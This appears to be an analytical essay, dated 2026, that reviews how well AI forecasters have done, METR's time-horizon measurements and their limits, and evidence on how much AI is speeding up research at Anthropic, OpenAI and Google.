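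AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone, including Todd, who had thought himself bullish. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. Less than two years later, Alpöge proved one, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. The panel's experts had given AI a 10 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, and Todd had given it 7 percent.

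*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website by AI Forecast Ledger, reports very different results for what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

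The two records conflict less than they seem to. A prediction that comes true eight months late is a miss in the ledger, but Todd treats it as nearly right. The ledger also includes bold statements to the press, whereas Todd mostly scores numbers that forecasters gave in answer to a set question. Some of the ledger's failed predictions, such as the one about radiologists, concern jobs, where progress has been much slower than on tests. The ledger's 20 percent success rate is also based on only five predictions, far too few for it to mean much.

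Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how a careful forecaster can go wrong within weeks. She works at METR, which measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes half the time. In January she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for a model released in February, and Cotra had raised her guess for December to over 100 hours. METR's estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, so she relied more on the model's results on individual tasks. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

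*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario and found an overall pace of about 65 percent. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75 percent. Todd cites a later range of 70 to 90 percent. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take 51 months, until the middle of 2029.

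This is a good result for such a dramatic scenario, but the forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how it is calculated. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories of prediction raises the February figure to 75 percent. Progress in coding time horizons was either 104 or 66 percent of the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the forecast model's central path or the published curve, which contained an error.

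Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw AI models that work through problems step by step in writing, training runs costing $100 million, and American restrictions on exports of AI chips. Some advances came sooner than he predicted. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy like a human expert in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The scenario is impressive, but it is hard to score because it gives no probabilities. People also remember it because it turned out well, and nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that didn't.

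| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold medal in 2035 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Long-standing mathematical problem solved in about 2054 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
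| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters on the panel | OpenAI and Anthropic together earning $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | Did not happen | Too fast |
| Hinton | Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Did not happen | Too fast |

### Older failures

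Predictions of human-level AI have a much worse record. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A decade earlier he had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, so he had better evidence than almost anyone that computers could reason. But he overestimated how much human work resembled proving theorems.

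In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found little difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions, or between predictions that had already failed and those whose dates had not yet passed. More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Critics of expert surveys still make this point, including the philosopher Émile Torres, who told reporters that such polls "don't have a good track record", according to BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*.

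Today's headline dates fit the pattern closely. Respondents to the 2023 survey put human-level AI 24 years away, and the panel's experts gave the same figure in 2026 for a somewhat different milestone. Perhaps people answer "about 25 years" when they think something will happen but can't see how. The researchers surveyed in 2016 are an exception, since they put human-level AI 45 years away.

These failures are limited as evidence against early dates, because a forecast of human-level AI that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. It has not arrived, so every forecast whose date has passed, including Simon's, was too early. On milestones that AI has reached, such as the Olympiad medal, forecasters could err either way, and recently most of them predicted dates that were too late. The history gives good reason to distrust confident dates from eminent people, but much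 less reason to think that those dates are always too early.

### From test scores to superintelligence

The record of people who were right about 2025 and 2026 deserves some weight in judging their forecasts about superintelligence, but less than its length suggests.

The scored questions provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old trend, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between. The faster trend continued, and that one outcome decided a whole group of questions. Suppose a bullish forecaster had given the faster trend 80 percent and a cautious one 50 percent (the numbers are invented). If five questions all depend on the trend, the result favours the bullish forecaster by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. Someone who treated the questions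 as five independent tests would multiply five factors of 1.6 together and get about 10, which could wrongly persuade a sceptic. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that the field has too few settled forecasts to check whether anyone's probabilities can be trusted.

Financial interest is hard to detect while AI is advancing quickly. A company leader who predicts fast progress may know something or may want to attract investors, and either motive would have produced a good forecasting record so far. Only a slowdown would distinguish the two, because a leader who knew something would then be expected to revise the forecast, while one seeking investment would not. People outside the companies who also predicted fast progress early, such as Kokotajlo, are better evidence on this point, although they too have staked their reputations on short timelines.

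A more basic difficulty is that superintelligence is a different kind of thing to predict from a test score. A test has a scale, a past trend and a top mark, but predicting when AI will be able to replace programmers also requires knowing what score is enough. The AI Futures Project concedes in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. A forecaster could therefore predict the next three years of time horizons exactly and still be wrong by years about when an Automated Coder will arrive.

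Todd and most of the other forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Moving all their dates earlier would therefore have improved their forecasts of mathematics and worsened their forecasts of employment. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over which of these two it resembles more.

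The researchers in the 2023 survey were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed. They thought AI would be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a great mathematical problem. The occupations they named as among the last to be automated fell most often in the "computer and mathematical" category. If the forecasts were only too slow, shifting the dates would correct them, but the error in order suggests that people don't know what makes a task hard for AI.

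Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades as questions become more unusual. They may find this out sooner for AI forecasters than for humans, because AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions. Nobody has yet measured this decline for a question as unusual as superintelligence.

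Kokotajlo's changing dates suggest that a good forecasting record settles little about timelines. After publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, he moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2030, and by November 2026 he and his colleagues were forecasting a SAR in 2027. The milestones differ slightly, and forecasters should revise their views in response to evidence. But his date for the larger event moved by two years or more in each direction over those nineteen months, even though his scenario was doing well on revenue and tolerably on most other measures.

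## Trends in what AI systems can do on tests

Most tests of AI have a maximum score, so they can't measure a model's further progress once it reaches that score. METR tried to avoid this problem by scoring models in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced these scores, called time horizons, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and a chart of them against models' release dates soon became a common starting point for arguments about timelines. Lee (2026) calls it the most famous chart in AI in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and warns that it might soon be obsolete.

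### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, such as writing a function or training a classifier, then pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used in early 2026 had no usable set of human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

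The model then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Models generally do worse on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task of length *t*, and the logarithm on the left is natural. A better model has a higher *α*, while *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50 percent the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). At 80 percent the left side is 1.39, and the horizon is 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*).

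Suppose that *α* is 2.4 and *β* is 0.6, with *t* in hours (the numbers are invented). The model's 50 percent horizon is then 2⁴, or 16 hours. Its 80 percent horizon is 3.2 hours, and its 99 percent horizon is just under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, partly because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR (2026) also explained in a January note that if faults in the tasks kept every model from scoring above 98 percent, every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero.

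A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and models usually finish several times faster. The person in the comparison is someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who doesn't know the project. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so the chance on a particular 16-hour task may be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Short tasks don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a model can't reach a long horizon by proving hundreds of theorems.

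### Extending the trend to a year of work

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Recent progress looked faster on the new suite. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, puts it at tenfold a year (one doubling every 3.6 months), compared with 3.3-fold on the old estimate. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizable share of companies' computing power. Presumably this is because companies could then no longer expand it much faster than their whole computing budget.

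That slowdown had not appeared by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. On an unrelated set of tasks, *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026, although language models estimated how long the tasks would take people.

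The trend line can be extended to a full work year, about 2,000 hours. In May 2026, METR could reliably measure horizons up to about 16 hours. Going from 16 to 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings, which would take 25 months at the recent pace and 49 months at the older one. But METR's published interval for the leading model at that time was 8.5 to 55 hours, so the table includes both ends of that interval, along with the 40-hour work week.

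| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 7.9 | 28 | 55 |
| 16 hours | 7.0 | 25 | 49 |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 55 hours | 5.2 | 19 | 36 |

The pace usually affects the wait more than the starting point does. Moving from one end of METR's interval to the other changes the wait by about 10 months at the fast pace and 19 months at the slow one. With a 16-hour start, switching from the fast pace to the slow one adds 24 months. The pace matters even more for more distant targets, because the uncertainty about the starting point stays at 2.7 doublings however far away the target is.

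Even the slowest combination in the table reaches a horizon of one work year in December 2030, 55 months after May 2026. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is imminent therefore gains little by using the older, slower trend. They would have to argue that the trend will not continue, or that a year-long horizon means less than it seems to.

One reason it could mean less is that half of the attempts still fail. On the invented curve above, the 80 percent horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50 percent horizon, which adds 8 months to the wait at the fast pace and 16 at the slow one. The 99 percent horizon is 7.7 doublings behind, which adds 28 months at the fast pace and 54 at the slow one. A company that wanted to hand over year-long projects with almost no failures could therefore wait more than twice as long as the usual calculation suggests.

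METR treats its human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in them, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A large systematic error in the human times moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every point on the chart moves by the same amount and the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one possible bias that could change the slope. If METR had stronger people on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the true trend would be faster than the measured one.

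A steady doubling time doesn't guarantee that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian compared how difficult they estimated each task to be for AI with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but their result makes it hard to know whether going from 40 hours to 400 will be easier or harder than earlier tenfold increases, because there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond the tasks they studied.

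### Why measurement is getting harder

By the spring of 2026 the best models were passing most of METR's tasks. Estimating a 50 percent horizon requires tasks across the range of lengths where models go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. When models fail few tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of long ones, and Cotra notes that the human completion times for these are more often guesses. Small choices in the analysis then visibly change the estimate. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its curve fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier models. In May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

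In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, as well as open-ended ones relevant to automating AI research. Growth on the checkable tasks was still exponential, but the models did poorly on open-ended tasks that involved designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, the models have improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgment. Perhaps a borderline proposal is competent but still not one a METR researcher would choose to run.

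Timing people on the longest tasks will soon be impractical. A 2,000-hour task takes one person a year, so four attempts would cost four years of salary. At the recent pace, AI time horizons would double three times in that year. METR therefore has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take. Open-ended tasks also need human judges.

Even a reliable measurement of a very long horizon would be hard to interpret. METR pointed out in its January note that the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do it without supervision. METR has no tasks that would distinguish these cases. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult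 to establish. Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

Tests with a maximum score have quickly stopped being useful. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, launched in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

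ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, when people could solve all its environments and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in a run that used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up the same model scored 70.3 percent, less than the 79 percent that Mowshowitz reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The software around a model can evidently add about 30 points to its score. But even the standard results are a remarkable improvement on the scores of under 1 percent eight months earlier.

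### Checkable work and judgment

These trends are strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at work where a computer can check the result. Every task in METR's original suite could be checked this way, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly sped up around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warns that the speedup may be smaller on tasks where answers are harder to check.

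The trends can't show that any particular time horizon amounts to superintelligence. A task's length is the time a person needs to complete it, so the scale can't measure work that nobody can do. Yet the ability to do such work is the main thing that would distinguish superintelligence from a very good AI employee. A model that could complete every software task any person has ever finished would have matched the best humans in one field, perhaps at much greater speed, without necessarily exceeding their abilities.

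Superintelligence also requires breadth, and time horizons differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and mathematics, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. At one doubling every four months, this gap is a lag of about two years, which would not change a forecast much. Slow growth would matter much more, since the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about 0.6 times a year, and at that rate a 125-fold improvement takes almost 12 years.

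People who expect superintelligence soon can reply that the methods that improved coding will also improve judgment, only a little later. Progress on designing evaluations supports them, as does METR's 2025 finding that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any field it examined. But "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above the bar" are only two verbal grades, given a year apart. They show improvement but don't measure how fast it is happening, so nobody can extrapolate from them to a date, as one can from time horizons.

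A more serious difficulty is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. For research taste, the evidence that a choice was right may take months to arrive and still be open to dispute. Companies could have AI models grade the attempts, but METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so a model trained on such grades might learn the grader's mistakes. This seems to be stronger evidence against the reply than the failed evaluation designs, because it concerns the method that is supposed to improve judgment. It is not decisive, since a grader worse than a person can still be good enough to learn from, and graders should improve too.

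Models with the highest test scores still fall short in ordinary work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models fell short in Epoch AI's trial, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

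## Measurements inside AI companies

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, but an AI company's researchers also use models that nobody else has. From 12 August to 29 October, another METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outsider has published at how fast a leading AI company is moving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development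 amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

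The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all other developers brings the estimate down to 1.4. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

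Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that interpretation, but only Anthropic can run them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Researchers told the team that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

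Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

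Anthropic's private numbers were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company called the speedup from AI significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

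Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold increase from a doubling. The difference matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR is more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

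### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra explains in three steps why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from better methods. Cotra estimates that they would have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both human labor and experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. If the two are equally important and experimental compute stays on trend, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in methods. Using a slightly wider range of 2 to 3 for methods, she gets a labor uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the uplift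 must be higher still to hold the new pace. Her rough estimate of the labor uplift needed is 10.

Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 12 in informal polls. Cotra says that this fits surprisingly well.

Tadepalli questions the assumption that experimental compute stayed on trend. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not publicly rule out experimental compute. He argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done should give them more chips, because otherwise they would have to wait for results. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which the pace of software progress depends on both inputs:

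pace of software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is the labor uplift and *C* is experimental compute as a multiple of its earlier trend. According to Tadepalli, twice as much experimental compute as the trend would raise the overall pace of progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI gave researchers no additional help. That number is easy to reproduce if better methods account for two-thirds of normal progress:

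1/3 + 2/3 × 2^0.45 ≈ 1.24

The same two-thirds gives Cotra's lower figure of 2.5 for methods, so one formula can represent both sides. The table uses this formula to calculate the labor uplift required for each estimate of the overall speedup. The formula doesn't account for easy ideas running out. Including that effect would raise every number in the last two columns.

| Overall speedup | Where the figure comes from | Uplift needed, experimental compute on trend | Uplift needed, experimental compute at twice trend |
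|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | Index, all developers | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | Index, Anthropic only | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | METR's main estimate | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 3.0 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 12.4 | 7.1 |

METR's range of uncertainty thus includes both AI making researchers 12 times faster and AI hardly speeding them up at all. Doubling experimental compute cuts the required uplift by almost half, but at METR's main estimate the required uplift is still threefold. To bring that down to 1.3, Anthropic would have needed between five and six times as much experimental compute as its trend implied.

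Six days after his first essay, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share falls below 50 percent if Anthropic scaled up its research compute in proportion to the uplift. In Greenblatt's model, when research compute and people's work increase by the same factor, people's work accounts for 55 percent of the combined effect. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by this 55 percent puts AI's share at 44 percent.

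Whether this counts against METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought or reassigned chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could fairly attribute both changes to AI, since neither would have happened without it. Someone forecasting next year still needs the division Tadepalli wants, because a company can't keep raising its experimental compute above trend indefinitely.

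The objection also assumes that Anthropic did what would have been best for its research. Experiments compete for chips with training runs and paying customers, so a company may be unable to expand them even if it wants to. METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and still guessed 80 percent, so it may have taken this into account, but the public version doesn't show whether it did. A figure for experimental compute over the past two years would resolve much of this argument, and Anthropic hasn't published one.

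### What people report about their own speed

In Slack polls, Anthropic's staff clicked on emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. The reported speedup had reached 12 by October 2026. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli had used a more cautious figure, 7, in an earlier explanation of METR's findings, but later decided that even this was implausible. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers or lose 91 percent of its experimental compute than give up the best AI models. The 98 percent figure fits the assumption that a team's effective speed grows with the square root of its size, so that losing a sevenfold speedup is like shrinking the team to one forty-ninth. The 91 percent figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers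 would reject both trades.

Cotra accepts this kind of consequence. She compares a tenfold uplift to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research that much by hiring any number of people. She takes this as a sign of how important the finding is, while Tadepalli takes it as a reason to doubt the number. Asking Anthropic's researchers which trades they would make would provide better evidence than either reaction.

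OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. According to Tadepalli, the median answer was 30 percent of the team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount. Under the assumptions above, the compute answer implies a labor uplift of 1.34 and the headcount answer 1.29. These figures are close, which is mildly reassuring about the method. Tadepalli calculates that uplifts of this size would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10 to 12 percent, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

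There are several reasons to think 1.3 is too low for Anthropic. The answers come from a different company. They also compare two AI models, not AI with no AI, so they leave out whatever help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. This omission matters less than it seems to, because METR also measured acceleration against a period when researchers already used AI. The median may also understate the overall benefit if a small group of heavy users gets most of it.

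The reported speedup of 12 has worse problems. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speedup. He would have been tempted to report that figure, although it covered one burst of work rather than his whole job. He also bets that people who say they are 12 times as productive would not say they are 1,100 percent more productive, which means the same thing. Work that AI does not speed up also limits the overall gain. A researcher who does half her work 12 times as fast and the rest at her usual speed finishes all of it only 1.8 times as fast.

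People have misjudged even whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it was making them faster. AI has improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that one of its models could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In that case the company had used a weak survey to argue that AI was doing less, so exaggeration by AI companies is not the only problem.

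Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes surveying employees who understand exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean, even if they aren't a representative sample. The survey would be cheap, and its results could change minds on both sides of the debate over timelines. Greenblatt writes that he would substantially shorten his timelines if the uplift proved much higher than he expects.

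### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI has released more detail about its own use of AI than Anthropic has. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Before June, AI agents at OpenAI worked fewer combined hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. So the benefits could well be concentrated among a minority of researchers.

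These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not how much it helps them. A day of an agent's work adds the same amount to the total whether the idea is good or bad. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. Tadepalli sees the same difficulty in separating causes at Anthropic.

The evidence on what kind of work agents do is more informative. They mostly write code, give technical help and monitor training runs, and very little of their output is high-level planning. Several teams that held regular sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one ended its sessions to concentrate on other improvements. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successful attempts in the previous six months needed at least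 one human intervention. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. This is what one would expect if AI were speeding up the execution of research more than decisions about what to research. METR's tests also found models weakest at making those decisions.

In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) added the survey of researchers and a version of the Epoch index for OpenAI's own models. Google published data on research automation in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models. Tadepalli finds Google's results closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

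He also thinks Google's recent progress is evidence against a large uplift. If better internal models let a company do faster research, the leaders should pull away. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading developer, and Tadepalli had seen the race as between OpenAI and Anthropic. Then Google released strong new models, including one that *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes as the company's strongest yet. Tadepalli has not seen a good explanation of how Google caught up if its internal models were weaker.

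Google's return may be due to its great deal of computing power or to ideas leaking from one company to the next. Its researchers may also have gained from AI, in which case all three companies could have sped up together. Tadepalli admits that Google probably remains behind on unreleased models. Google's return still counts against the idea that whoever has the best internal model will leave everyone else behind, at least at the present level of automation, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the uplift at Anthropic.

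### Test scores against work at the office

Naam uses the same company data to argue against forecasts based on test scores. OpenAI and Google now publish the length of the tasks their models can complete inside the company, measured by the time a person would need. Naam compared these published time horizons with the ones that each model's index score would imply on METR's scale. At an 80 percent success rate, the implied horizon was 33 times the published one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

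For 1 September, Naam's reconstruction from test scores gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. That implies estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These ratios are larger than the 33 and 41 from the matched comparison, partly because they compare each company's estimate with the best models from any company, so the matched comparison is fairer.

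Naam blames the tests, which favour clear-cut tasks over messy ordinary work. METR likewise says that its own finding covers well-specified tasks and that the link to broader ability is uncertain. Naam and METR could therefore both be right. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast on tests while remaining far less useful on messy projects than one would expect from their scores.

Naam responds to three criticisms of his comparison. Some critics say the index is a poor basis for the calculation because it was not designed to predict time horizons, and converting a score into hours introduces error, especially for models beyond the range METR can measure. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the conversion would have to be badly wrong to explain all of it. The human times may be a bigger problem. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas an estimate for an OpenAI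 researcher working on familiar code would be shorter, which would make the AI's horizon look shorter too.

Other critics say Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published anything as detailed, and he calls on it to do so. A lead would not explain the ratios, since they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own test scores. It would matter for timelines, though, because it would take only one company automating its research to start an intelligence explosion.

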